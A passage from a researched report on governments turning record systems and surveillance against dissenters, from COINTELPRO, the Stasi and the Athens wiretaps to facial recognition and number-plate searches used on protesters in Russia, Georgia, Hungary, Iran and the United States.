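The FBI's COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program") went beyond selective enforcement. From 1956 to 1971, agents took methods developed against foreign spies and used them against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black organisations and the student left. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 approved actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. They also used ordinary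 enforcement systems, reporting targets' offences to local police and arranging a tax audit of a professor to distract him from politics. In another case, they obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an investigation that would keep him away from the Democratic convention.

FBI officials complained that court rulings had made it impossible to prosecute Communists, and they saw covert action as the only tool left. They also said they were preventing violence, and some of their targets, such as the Klan, were violent. They regarded the Klan programme as one of their most successful. But the programme for Black "hate groups" included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to non-violence. No one at the bureau could define "New Left" more precisely than "more or less an attitude", so agents could add almost any student protester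 to the target list.

The Church Committee found more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters. At one point, the bureau listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI carried out over 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but prosecutors brought no cases under the main laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government.

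The FBI closed its COINTELPRO programmes in April 1971, a month after activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. Inspectors inside the government had not ended the programmes, and the Church Committee found three similar operations after the closure. The weak rules on tax data lasted longer. The IRS had never required the FBI to say exactly why it wanted a return, and in 1974 alone the IRS gave federal agencies more than 29,000 returns belonging to 8,210 taxpayers.

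### Wiretaps in Athens and the United States

Many countries require phone companies to build in a way for police with legal authorisation to listen to calls. The exchange copies the call and sends the copy to the police while the conversation continues normally. In 2004 someone used this function at Vodafone Greece to spy on the country's leaders.

Vodafone's exchanges contained the tapping function, but the company had not bought the software for managing and recording taps. The intruders installed hidden software that switched the function on and sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. According to The Intercept (2015), they targeted more than 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, cabinet ministers, the mayor of Athens and journalists.

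In early 2005, engineers investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive found the tapping software by accident. Vodafone removed it in March. The next day, the family of Costas Tsalikidis, a Vodafone engineer, found him dead. The public did not learn of the tapping until 2006. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Greece had not properly investigated his death.

In *The Athens Affair* (2007), the main technical account of the tapping, Prevelakis and Spinellis thought the culprits had either broken in from outside or had inside help. The Intercept explored whether a rogue operation by America's National Security Agency was responsible. No court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

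Computer scientists drew a lesson from the Athens wiretapping that did not depend on who was responsible. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin argued that built-in wiretap facilities invite abuse and stressed the need for logs and proper procedures. Spinellis agreed in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* and added that both had been badly lacking in Athens. The tax and census cases involved officials who agreed to share their agency's records or act on them, whereas the Athens wiretapping needed only the police capability and someone skilled enough to reach it.

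A 1994 law requires American phone companies to provide similar access. In October 2024 reporters revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about law enforcement requests. The Athens intruders used the tapping function itself to listen, while the confirmed theft from the American wiretap systems was of information about who was under investigation. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI suspected.

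### The Stasi was built for repression

East Germany's ruling party founded the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, in 1950 to protect the party's power. Unlike systems that were later turned against dissent, the Stasi had spying on critics as part of its job from the beginning. Its size shows how much labour close surveillance of a whole population used to take.

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or about one in every 59 inhabitants. Historians' estimates of the number of informers vary, but not enough to change the overall scale. Officers had to recruit each informer, meet them regularly, and write up and file what they said, while other staff steamed open letters and listened to phone calls. The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files. Machines can now do parts of this work at much lower cost.

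From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly tried to avoid arresting its critics, because political prisoners embarrassed East Germany abroad. Instead, officers spread rumours, arranged failures at work and encouraged quarrels within dissident groups, a practice they called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Some of these methods closely resemble COINTELPRO's. But the FBI hid its most harmful methods from the elected officials who were meant to control it, while the Stasi was carrying out the ruling party's policy. Exposure could therefore embarrass the FBI into stopping, but East Germans had to bring down the government to stop the Stasi. After mass protests in the autumn of 1989, citizens occupied the Stasi's regional offices in December and its Berlin headquarters in January 1990.

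### Who helped, and what stopped them

In the Dutch, Census Bureau and IRS cases, someone had already collected the sensitive information, often for a defensible reason, and the later user mainly needed access to it. The Dutch register recorded religion, the US census recorded race, and the IRS's Special Service Staff took over the FBI's lists.

Willing insiders were as important as the data. Seltzer and Anderson concluded that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism motivated Lentz, Dedrick and several other statisticians more than ideology, patriotism or fear did. The statisticians were respected and good at their jobs, and they wanted others to use their systems. The IRS staff who handled the activists' cases were less eager, but most treated a request from head office as an order. Athens is the exception, since nobody has shown that an insider took part.

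The safeguards inside these systems failed in different ways. Congress suspended census confidentiality, IRS districts could refuse cases but seldom did, and Vodafone lacked the records that might have revealed the taps. The misuse usually ended because of events outside the normal chain of control: a burglary, a fault in text messaging, a popular uprising or an advancing army. The Special Service Staff comes closest to an internal correction, but Alexander was new and had no stake in the unit, and newspapers had already begun to write about it.

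The cases differ most in how much harm they did. The tax unit subjected people to unjustified audits, while the Dutch register helped the occupiers find people whom they then murdered. American taxpayers could go to court, talk to reporters and vote, and the people using their files did not want to kill them. The level of detail in the records does not explain the difference in harm, since IRS files contained far more about a person than a Dutch index card did.

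### Missing cases

The five cases are good evidence that officials can turn ordinary systems against people, and of how they do it, but they cannot show how often this happens. Researchers look where there are victims, trials and inquiries. The twentieth century had a great many censuses, tax offices and population registers, and the ones nobody abused left none of these to study. Seltzer and Anderson warn that even their own collection may not be representative.

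The record also omits abuse that nobody discovered. The 1943 release of names was proved more than sixty years later, and only because two researchers kept searching the archives. The Church Committee had full access to IRS documents and staff, which few governments have allowed. The United States may therefore look worse than countries that kept their files closed.

Refusals are probably the hardest to find. Seltzer and Anderson include René Carmille, who ran France's wartime statistics service, among the officials whose plans for new data collection put people in danger. Others honour him as a member of the Resistance who sabotaged the processing of records on Jews. If he did, he had good reason to leave no record of it. He died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945.

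## How have automated systems been used against protesters in Russia, Georgia, Hungary and Iran?

In the older cases, officials searched files and compiled lists by hand. Police in Russia, Georgia and Iran have since used cameras and software to do part of this work, and Hungary changed its law in 2025 to let its police do the same.

### Moscow's metro

Moscow's metro has a camera system called Sfera that compares passengers' faces with a list of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a match, it alerts officers at the station, who stop the passenger. City officials presented it as a way to find wanted criminals and missing people.

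The police also used it on activists. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, officers stopped people who had attended earlier protests, along with some journalists, in the metro on or around public holidays such as Russia Day on 12 June, when the authorities expected demonstrations. Officers often held people for a few hours and released them without charge.

OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, reported 141 such detentions by the end of 2022. The real number may well be higher, because the group relies heavily on detainees contacting it. The count also depends on what officers told the people they stopped, since the police do not publish their list or the alerts. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. That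 larger figure includes people police identified after a protest, while the metro detentions were meant to keep people from reaching one.

These preventive detentions skip most of the enforcement chain. The passenger has broken no rule that day, so the system detects only their presence. Someone had already made the decision by adding their name to the target list. The detention itself is the penalty, and a person released without charge has no conviction to appeal. Sania and colleagues, who studied six systems including Sfera, found that centralised systems run by the executive, particularly by security and military institutions, often have no formal oversight.

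Sfera does a different job from Face Pay, the metro's payment service, though some accounts treat them as one system. Face Pay, which opened across the metro in October 2021, lets passengers who choose to join link a photograph to a bank card and pay by looking at a camera at the turnstile. Sfera searches the faces of everyone who passes its cameras, whether or not they have joined Face Pay.

Face Pay and the police facial recognition system may still share equipment or data. Privacy campaigners raised this concern when Face Pay opened, and the city replied that it would keep passengers' data secure. Outsiders have no good way to check. But police already have access to passport photographs, so they do not need Face Pay to recognise someone, and refusing to sign up gives an activist little protection.

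### Georgia's fines for blocking roads

Georgia's government went much further by using its cameras to impose heavy fines. In November 2024, a month after an election that the opposition said was rigged, the ruling Georgian Dream party suspended the country's bid to join the European Union. Crowds began gathering every evening outside parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi. Police used water cannon, rubber bullets and beatings, and the country's Public Defender recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*. The crowds kept coming back, and protesters then began to receive fines.

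Georgia's parliament raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari (about $1,800) in December 2024, which was about twice the average monthly income, according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025). A second package of laws, signed on 6 February 2025, let police impose the fine without first getting a court's approval. OC Media's *Georgian police impose massive fines on protesters for ‘blocking roads’* notes that people who wanted to contest a fine now had to start the legal challenge themselves. Because Georgian law classes the offence as administrative, the accused also lacked the protections of a criminal trial.

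Police usually said they issued the fines because too few people had turned up to justify closing the road. The rule is sensible in principle, since a small crowd can fit on the pavement. But many of the people fined said that Rustaveli Avenue was already closed when they arrived. Tinatin Shkubuliani, who teaches children with special needs, told OC Media that she had walked on the closed road for about five minutes and gone home. Human Rights Watch describes a 60-year-old man with around 70 fines, some of them for standing on roads that police had closed. Standing on a road that is already closed does not hold up traffic, so keeping cars moving cannot explain those fines.

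The cameras identified people through a system called Polyface, which the Interior Ministry has bought from the Moscow company Papillon since 2013. AlgorithmWatch worked out how it operates from tender documents, the product's public documentation and footage from the cameras. It found three ways in which the ministry could use the system:

- A camera scans the crowd by itself, rests on each visible face for a few seconds and moves on to the next.
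- An operator points a camera at a chosen person, zooms in and searches for the face in a database.
- Staff load a target list in advance, and the software alerts them when someone on it appears.

The searches draw on civil registry photographs, and in 2024 the ministry also asked to be able to search images from social media. Its 2018 contract allowed 30 officials to search at the same time, a limit the 2024 contract removed.

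Contracts show what the ministry bought, but not how often officers used each function. Footage offers limited evidence of that use. In one clip, a human operator seems to be pointing the camera at the most active demonstrators, while in another it pauses on one face after another, as the automatic mode would. The closest thing to an official admission was a prosecutor's accidental remark in court. Nika Simonishvili, a lawyer who has handled dozens of protest cases, recalls her saying, "We use Artificial Intelligence," before a colleague grabbed her arm and told her to be quiet.

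In the winter of 2024–25, a change in the law made each identification far more costly for the person identified. Better software probably did not set off the wave of fines, since Polyface had been in place for more than a decade and the ministry received its latest upgrade in June 2025, months after the fines had begun.

The system's supplier, Papillon, creates a separate risk because Russian law requires it to cooperate with Russia's security services on demand. Russian troops also occupy about a fifth of Georgia. Nobody has confirmed that Russia has obtained data from the system, but Georgians who protest in favour of joining the EU have reason to worry about the Russian government as well as their own.

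People still decided whom to fine, but they did little checking. According to InterPressNews' *GYLA*, the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association said that the only evidence in such cases was typically photographs from facial recognition cameras, which courts accepted while largely ignoring the context. Defence lawyers told Human Rights Watch that courts never questioned the officers who claimed to have recognised protesters in the footage. A photograph of someone standing on a road cannot show who closed the road or whether that person had any chance to leave.

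These accounts come mostly from defence lawyers and people the courts had fined, who have an interest in stressing the weakness of the evidence. The Interior Ministry publishes too little data to check how often judges cancelled a fine. Still, the lawyers describe the same pattern in dozens of cases. The lawyers' association put the fines at more than 600,000 lari by 7 February 2025 and 2 million lari by 18 March. At 5,000 lari each, that is about 120 fines by the first date and 400 by the second.

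Gota Chanturia, a teacher and education researcher, received 73 of these fines, totaling 365,000 lari, or almost 14 years of average Georgian income. His lawyer said that the police had presented short clips of him standing peacefully on the road near parliament, and that the courts confirmed the fines without considering whether the total was proportionate.

Automation mattered most in cases like his. Recognising one man on 73 occasions would once have required an officer who knew his face to be there each time, or someone to watch weeks of video. According to Giorgi Lubaretsi, a Georgian cybersecurity expert quoted by AlgorithmWatch, after the system has identified someone at one protest, it can find them at every other protest on record.

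The penalty was partly automatic too. AlgorithmWatch reports the case of Nino (not her real name), a lecturer. In mid-March 2025 a judge's assistant phoned to summon her to a hearing about a protest two and a half months earlier. The court fined her 5,000 lari but never sent her the ticket, and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen. She raised the money from friends and supporters in half an hour, then stopped going to the daily protests because she did not want to ask them again. Luka, a winemaker with three fines, routes his money through another person's account in case the authorities freeze his own.

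Solidarity funds paid many of the fines until the government seized the funds' accounts. Lawyers urged people to appeal, partly to prepare cases for the European Court of Human Rights and partly to take up the time of police and judges. Saba Brachveli, a lawyer at the Open Society Foundation, told OC Media that this would slow down new fines. His argument assumes that officials, not cameras, limit how many people the state can punish.

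In early October 2025, courts began jailing people for repeated offences. Tbilisi City Court gave Nika Narsia 15 days and Konstantine Mikaia 10, according to OC Media's *After heavy fines, Georgia begins jailing protesters for repeatedly ‘blocking roads’*. The judge reviewed 19 fines against Narsia from April and May and cancelled three because the time limit had passed. The jail term replaced the other 16, but Narsia said he still had 28 unpaid fines from February. He cut short a trip abroad to serve the sentence quickly and get to a large demonstration on 4 October.

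In October 2025, parliament went further and made it a crime to repeatedly block a road or wear a mask at a protest, with up to two years in prison, or four for organisers. Demonstrators who moved onto the pavement found that protests there now had to be registered with the state too. In 2026, calling the government illegitimate also became a crime. By June 2026 the protest had lasted more than 580 days, and AlgorithmWatch reported that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, still gathered on Rustaveli Avenue every evening.

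Georgian police did not need cameras for many of their arrests. In 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, the authorities punished 6,725 people for disobeying police orders and 4,444 for petty hooliganism, and imposed detention in 6,504 cases. Not all of them were protesters, but Human Rights Watch says that police often use both charges against protesters. An officer can arrest someone for disobedience on the spot, and facial recognition allowed the authorities to also punish people who had already gone home.

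### Hungary's Pride ban

Hungary's government prepared a similar system against Pride marches but hardly used it. In 2021, under prime minister Viktor Orbán, parliament restricted under-18s' access to content that portrays or promotes homosexuality or gender change. On 18 March 2025 it extended the restriction to public assemblies, which let police ban marches that broke it. Parliament passed the 2025 changes within 24 hours and without public debate, according to *Legal analysis* by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

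The Hungarian government said the ban was meant to protect children. In April 2025, parliament amended the constitution to put children's rights above every other right except the right to life. Supporters could therefore present the ban as an ordinary safety rule that police would enforce like an age limit on alcohol.

Attending a banned march became an infraction, a minor offence with a fine of up to €500. The tax authorities could collect the fine after 30 days even if the person had appealed. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) adds that nobody could do community service or go to jail instead of paying, and argues that this deprived people of a way to show civil disobedience.

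The same 2025 package let police use facial recognition on people suspected of any infraction, even jaywalking. Hungarian law had allowed it in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for infractions that could lead to jail. Sweden's surveillance laws also expanded gradually, but in Hungary the last and largest step took one day and had an obvious target.

Hungarian police can ask for a face search in two ways, and the choice affects the risk of misidentification. Under the standard procedure, experts at a forensic institute compare the image with a register of identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. They report a match only if two of them independently reach the same conclusion. For infractions, police can connect to the system directly. The software returns the five closest faces in the register, and the police decide which one may be the suspect.

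At least four of those five people must be innocent, and all five may be if the photograph is poor. Under the faster procedure, the police force that wants to identify someone chooses among them without the two experts.

How well the software works is unknown. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities for its name, accuracy, speed and capacity, but they refused. Police bodies said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. When the union asked how they would handle thousands of identified demonstrators at once, they replied only that the law allowed them to merge related cases.

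EDRi concluded that police could probably open a case during a march and identify people almost immediately, and argued that this would break the EU's AI Act. It based this on the wording of the law and the usual police practice of filming assemblies. It had no evidence that police had identified people this way at a Pride march.

Through May and June 2025, police and judges disagreed over which marches the ban covered. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* records five police bans on marches planned by civil society groups. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned three of them because the police had not given adequate evidence for their claims. Police also used the rule, which concerned what children might see, to ban events because of who was organising them or speaking at them. In July, the Kúria upheld a ban on an assembly to celebrate human rights, which police had justified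 by citing a transgender speaker and an openly gay organiser. In September, police in Pécs banned an event for World Animal Day because its organiser had close ties to the local Pride march.

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a ban. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event and said that the assembly law did not apply. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2025) gives an organisers' turnout figure of 100,000 to 200,000, ILGA-Europe says about 300,000, and the organisers later claimed as many as 400,000. Even by the lowest estimate, proceeding against every participant would have meant at least 100,000 cases. The police announced that they would not proceed against participants.

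Prosecutors did charge two organisers. In January 2026 they charged Karácsony, the mayor of the capital, and in February they charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a banned march in Pécs that drew about 10,000 people. In both cases they asked for a fine without a trial. Neither case needed facial recognition, since both men had acted openly. In March 2026 the courts suspended both cases and asked the Constitutional Court to review the law.

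Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. Nine days later the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on the 2021 law. Hungary had argued that the law protected minors and parents' right to raise their children according to their beliefs. According to the court's press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026), the court accepted that these aims could justify some restrictions and that states have room to decide what harms children. But it found that the law treated any portrayal of homosexuality or gender change as harmful, whatever its content, and so stigmatised a group of people. For the first time in a case against a member state, it also found a separate breach of the EU treaty article that lists the Union's values.

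The judgment concerned the 2021 law, not the assembly ban or facial recognition, but it undermined the ban, which was based on a paragraph that the court had found unlawful. Prosecutors therefore dropped the charges against both men, according to Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*.

In June 2026, under the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, police let Budapest Pride go ahead although the ban was still law. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that police could have cited the EU ruling as their reason but did not. He suspected that they had banned the march in 2025 because Orbán wanted them to and allowed it in 2026 because the government had changed. If he is right, police could start enforcing the ban again under a different government.

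Six organisations therefore asked the new government that month to repeal the ban and return the facial recognition law to its earlier form, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported. They also wanted a public consultation on which offences were serious enough to justify the technology.

On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament rewrote the child protection law. The law now covers content that could seriously impair a child's development and no longer mentions sexual orientation, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). This removed the prohibition that the assembly ban depended on. Neither Meduza nor Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, mentions any change to the facial recognition rules. Those rules apply to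 every infraction, so they can outlast the ban that prompted them. A future government could use them against a different group just by adding a new rule about assemblies.

### Iran's headscarf warnings

Iran's system looks the most like an ordinary traffic camera. Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Mass protests broke out after Mahsa Amini died in morality police custody in September 2022, and many women stopped wearing a headscarf in defiance. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who broke the law. They said they wanted to prevent resistance to the law, which officials defended as protecting the family and public morals.

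Enforcement often centred on cars. If Iranian police had a report or picture of a bareheaded woman in a car, they could trace its registered owner from the number plate and text them a warning. After further offences, the owner could be ordered not to drive the car for a set time, or the car could be seized. Because police could punish owners for what a passenger wore, a father or taxi driver had a reason to enforce the dress rule himself. In Britain, by contrast, police first ask a speeding car's owner who was driving.

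According to police figures cited by Amnesty International, police sent almost a million warning texts and about 133,000 orders to keep a car off the road between mid-April and mid-June 2023. They seized 2,000 cars, roughly one for every 500 warnings, and referred just over 4,000 people to the courts. Seizing a car requires officers, a tow truck and somewhere to put it, while sending another text takes almost no work.

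Announcements about smart cameras in Iran probably made the system sound more automatic than it was. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, a mobile app that let police and approved members of the public report the number plate of a car with a bareheaded woman in it, after which the owner could receive a text. In those cases a person spotted the woman, and the software only passed on the report. The mission also described drones in public places and facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

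The warnings did not restore general obedience. Women continued to go bareheaded in Tehran and other cities, and in December 2024 the authorities held back a harsher headscarf law that parliament had already passed. The texts may still have deterred some people, since a family that needed its car for work had much to lose, but far more people broke the rule than the state was willing or able to punish.

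The headscarf system did not deter the uprising that spread across Iran in January 2026. The government shut down the internet, and security forces shot and killed thousands of people. Neither action depended on the headscarf system or required the state to identify anyone. Police may have used cameras and phone records to find people afterwards, but this is hard to confirm because Iranian police seldom reveal how they found a detainee.

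### Which steps still needed people

The four governments automated identification more than anything else. People still chose targets and decided cases, but how much work they had to do varied widely by country.

| Place | Finding and identifying people | Deciding the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Software compares passengers with a police list | Police choose the list, and officers stop the passenger | Usually a few hours in detention |
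| Georgia | Cameras capture faces, and software searches official photographs | Police impose the fine, and judges mostly confirm it | Fine, frozen bank account, later jail |
| Hungary | Software returns the five closest faces | Police choose one and decide whether to open a case | Fine of up to €500, with no cases against Budapest marchers |
| Iran | Cameras, officers and app users report cars, and the plate leads to the owner | Police order the penalty, and courts handle some cases | Text warning, driving ban or seizure of the car |

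Moscow's police needed officers at the right station within minutes of an alert, which limited them to a fairly short list of people. Iran's police could warn almost anyone but had to send someone to collect a car. Georgia avoided both problems because a bank can freeze an account without anyone going near its owner. This is probably the main reason Georgia could punish the same people dozens of times, even though its cameras work much like Moscow's.

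Judges could have slowed this down. Hungary's supreme court asked the police for evidence and overturned several bans, although it upheld others. In Georgia, each fine was based on a photograph and an officer's word, and a court that asked who had closed the road would have had to cancel some of the fines.

Georgia and Hungary also made it an offence to cover one's face at a protest. In Hungary the penalty is up to a year in prison, even if the police have allowed the march and the person shows identification when asked. Someone who wears a mask to avoid a €500 fine for attending a banned march therefore risks a prison sentence.

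## What has happened in the United States, Canada, Israel and India?

Hungary's Pride ban collapsed after a court ruling and a change of government. The United States, Canada, Israel and India also hold competitive elections and have courts that can rule against the government. Officials in all four have nevertheless used systems meant for immigration control, ordinary crime, counter-terrorism or missing children on protesters or people near them. The cases differ mainly in how much the public could find out and whether officials then had to stop.

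### Face scans in Minneapolis

American immigration agents carry an app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. An agent photographs a person's face, and the app looks for a match in passport records, visa files and photographs taken at the border, according to Mother Jones (2026). People gave the government most of these pictures to travel, and agents can use them to identify a stranger on the street.

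Agents began using the app in May 2025. A journalist revealed it a month later, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not confirm that it existed until January 2026, by which time agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Court filings revealed that DHS keeps the images for 15 years, including those of American citizens. In 2023, a senior border official had told a reporter that his agency held citizens' data for no more than 12 hours. DHS calls the app a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status.

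In the winter of 2025–26, DHS sent a large force of agents to Minneapolis. Many residents followed the agents' cars and filmed arrests, and in January agents shot and killed two of these observers, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Hours after Good's death, a dozen agents surrounded Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, an Uber driver and US citizen, and demanded proof of his citizenship. He refused and filmed them. An agent scanned his face with an app, which Abdullahi says returned the profile of someone called Ali. The agents tried again, failed to identify him and left. DHS would not comment on his account and has not published the app's error rate.

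Abdullahi was waiting for a fare, not protesting. There is good evidence that agents used facial recognition on protesters and observers, but it seldom shows which software they used. Activists told Biometric Update that agents in and around Minneapolis had told at least seven citizens that they were being recorded with the technology. Agents there had at least two systems, Mobile Fortify and a service from Clearview AI, which has collected billions of pictures from the internet. They could also look up number plates. An observer whom an agent greets by name usually cannot tell which of these the agent used to identify her.

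In June 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, acknowledged to Congress that his department had used facial recognition on people gathered outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that protests there had led to violent clashes and dozens of arrests. Police can reasonably try to identify someone who attacks an officer. But Mullin said the department would also find and arrest people who "verbally assault our officers", and shouting at an agent is often lawful.

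Some observers then lost privileges unrelated to protest. Michael Khalili of Minneapolis belonged to Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through the border. In March 2026 agents stopped him, photographed him and his number plate and told him to stop following them. The next day he received an email revoking his membership without explanation. The government restored it after a journalist asked about it, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). Khalili later requested the log of searches for his name, licence and number plate in state vehicle records. It showed two searches from before he began observing and 55 since March.

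The log shows that officers kept looking him up, but not why. The timing of the email is suspicious, and officials who had a security reason for revoking his membership would probably not have restored it when a reporter called. Observers in other states describe the same sequence.

Khalili stopped observing after prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists in June with conspiring to impede or injure officers. One count concerned following immigration vehicles across state lines, on a day when a state trooper warned Khalili about doing much the same. The case followed two investigations that Homeland Security Investigations, the department's detective branch, opened shortly after Pretti's death. According to The Intercept (2026), a defence lawyer's filing showed that agents had used their tactics against labour unions and protest groups, and that one investigation was called "Operation Puppet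 Master". Impeding an officer by force is a crime, so whether this is law enforcement or political punishment depends largely on what the 15 people did.

### The denials in Maine

The best evidence about what happens to observers' data comes from a smaller operation in Maine. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, was driving to work in a car belonging to their spouse, Carly Williams. Pantos stopped for a few minutes to watch agents and noticed one photographing number plates. Hours later a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams. By her account, he told her that people who did this sort of thing were being added to a domestic terrorist watch list. In March a border officer pulled the couple aside on their way back from Quebec and asked about Williams's car, although they were travelling in their other car.

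Another agent in Maine had told an observer on video that DHS had "a nice little database". Two observers sued in February, and DHS replied that it ran no database of domestic terrorists. The judge refused an emergency order on 23 March. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that he had seen no evidence of a protester database or that the two observers were in one, and that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency involved, had disavowed the agents' behaviour.

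A month later Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE, wrote to members of Congress. In the letter, which Joffe-Block obtained, Lyons again denied that ICE had a database of protesters or a "separate, standalone database" of people it had not arrested. But he also wrote that ICE keeps what it collects about such people as an official government record. The denials and the observers' stories can therefore both be true, because ICE could record protesters in the databases it already has.

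The observers' lawyers say this is what happened. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, draws on internal messages and sworn testimony. According to the motion, the agent who phoned Williams also classified her in an investigative database, under a label redacted in the public version, and this record led to the questioning at the border. By the couple's account, Pantos was the one who had stopped to watch, so the record apparently named the car's owner instead of its driver.

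The motion also describes agents leading observers to the observers' own homes, to show that they knew the address. When one team reported doing this, the operation's command centre answered, "Take em home." An official testifying for the department said that agents could do this, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. In March the government's lawyers had told the judge that the agents were acting on their own.

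One side selected this evidence, and the judge has not adopted it as findings. According to the motion itself, a senior official told agents to let people exercise their First Amendment rights, which protect speech and assembly. But the observers' lawyers could examine agents from only two of the 24 teams sent to Maine, so they probably have not found every such record.

Two broader lawsuits followed. In July the privacy group EPIC and three observers alleged that DHS has a secret policy of collecting information on people engaged in protected activity. In September the campaign group Common Cause asked a court in Washington, D.C., to stop the intimidation of observers nationwide. The existence of a national policy has not been proven. Also in September, a judge dismissed a separate Minnesota case about force used on protesters and observers, according to *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force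 during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* (O'Neal, 2026).

So far, press coverage has led to a few travel privileges being restored. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* listed no relief for the Maine observers as of late August, six months after they sued. Meanwhile, ICE was planning to give thousands of local police officers its face-scanning technology, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

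### Protest searches in the Flock logs

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, runs a national network of cameras that photograph every passing car and record its number plate, colour and make. Police departments buy the cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects, and most let other departments search their data. The system logs each search, along with a reason that the officer types in.

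EFF, an American digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Officers at more than 50 agencies had linked hundreds of these searches to protests. Nineteen of those agencies had run searches connected with the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. Officers often gave only the word "protest" as the reason for a search.

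Some of the searches were very broad. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. Police in Lubbock, Texas, looked for one Tennessee number plate across 5,966 camera networks after a rally about immigration and mental health. Three agencies tracked Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group whose members enter factory farms. The Border Patrol searched seven times for a driver who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles. Agents said he then slowed down in front of one and forced it to brake hard, and prosecutors charged him.

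Other searches were meant to protect protesters. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip that someone planned to harm people at a demonstration. Protest searches made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, although an officer could easily have hidden one by giving a vague reason. About a fifth of all the searches EFF reviewed had a vague reason such as "investigation".

The logs record officers' searches and what they typed, but not whether a crime lay behind each search. That is hard to establish in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where police logged at least 38 protest searches in 2025. Captain Shane Tuell told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that the department only looked for people suspected of crimes at protests, never for people exercising their rights, though he knew of no arrests at protests that year. But the city's public safety commissioner had told a councillor that monitoring vehicles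 at protests would "not be unusual", even if nobody had committed a crime. Another councillor, who supports the cameras, said that police might note the plate of a car circling a protest in case it turned up at the next one. If police do this, they are using the cameras to follow people from one protest to another.

American courts have mostly held that police need no warrant to query such a database, so publicity put more pressure on Flock than lawsuits did. In August 2026, about nine months after EFF published its analysis, the company cut its standard storage time from 30 days to seven. It will also require a case code for every search by 1 January 2027, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). The ACLU (2026) pointed out that officers had easily got round its earlier rules on stating a reason for a search.

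The protest searches were only part of what forced the change. Many people were angrier that officers had used the cameras to track former partners, or had run searches on behalf of immigration agents. More than 50 agencies and local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026. A town council can take any of these steps in one evening, without proving that anyone misused the data.

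### Canada's frozen bank accounts

Canadian officials openly used a financial system against protesters. In late January 2022, truckers and others opposed to Covid vaccine rules drove to Ottawa and parked in the streets around parliament. The "Freedom Convoy" stayed for about three weeks, while related protests blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, the first under the 1988 Emergencies Act.

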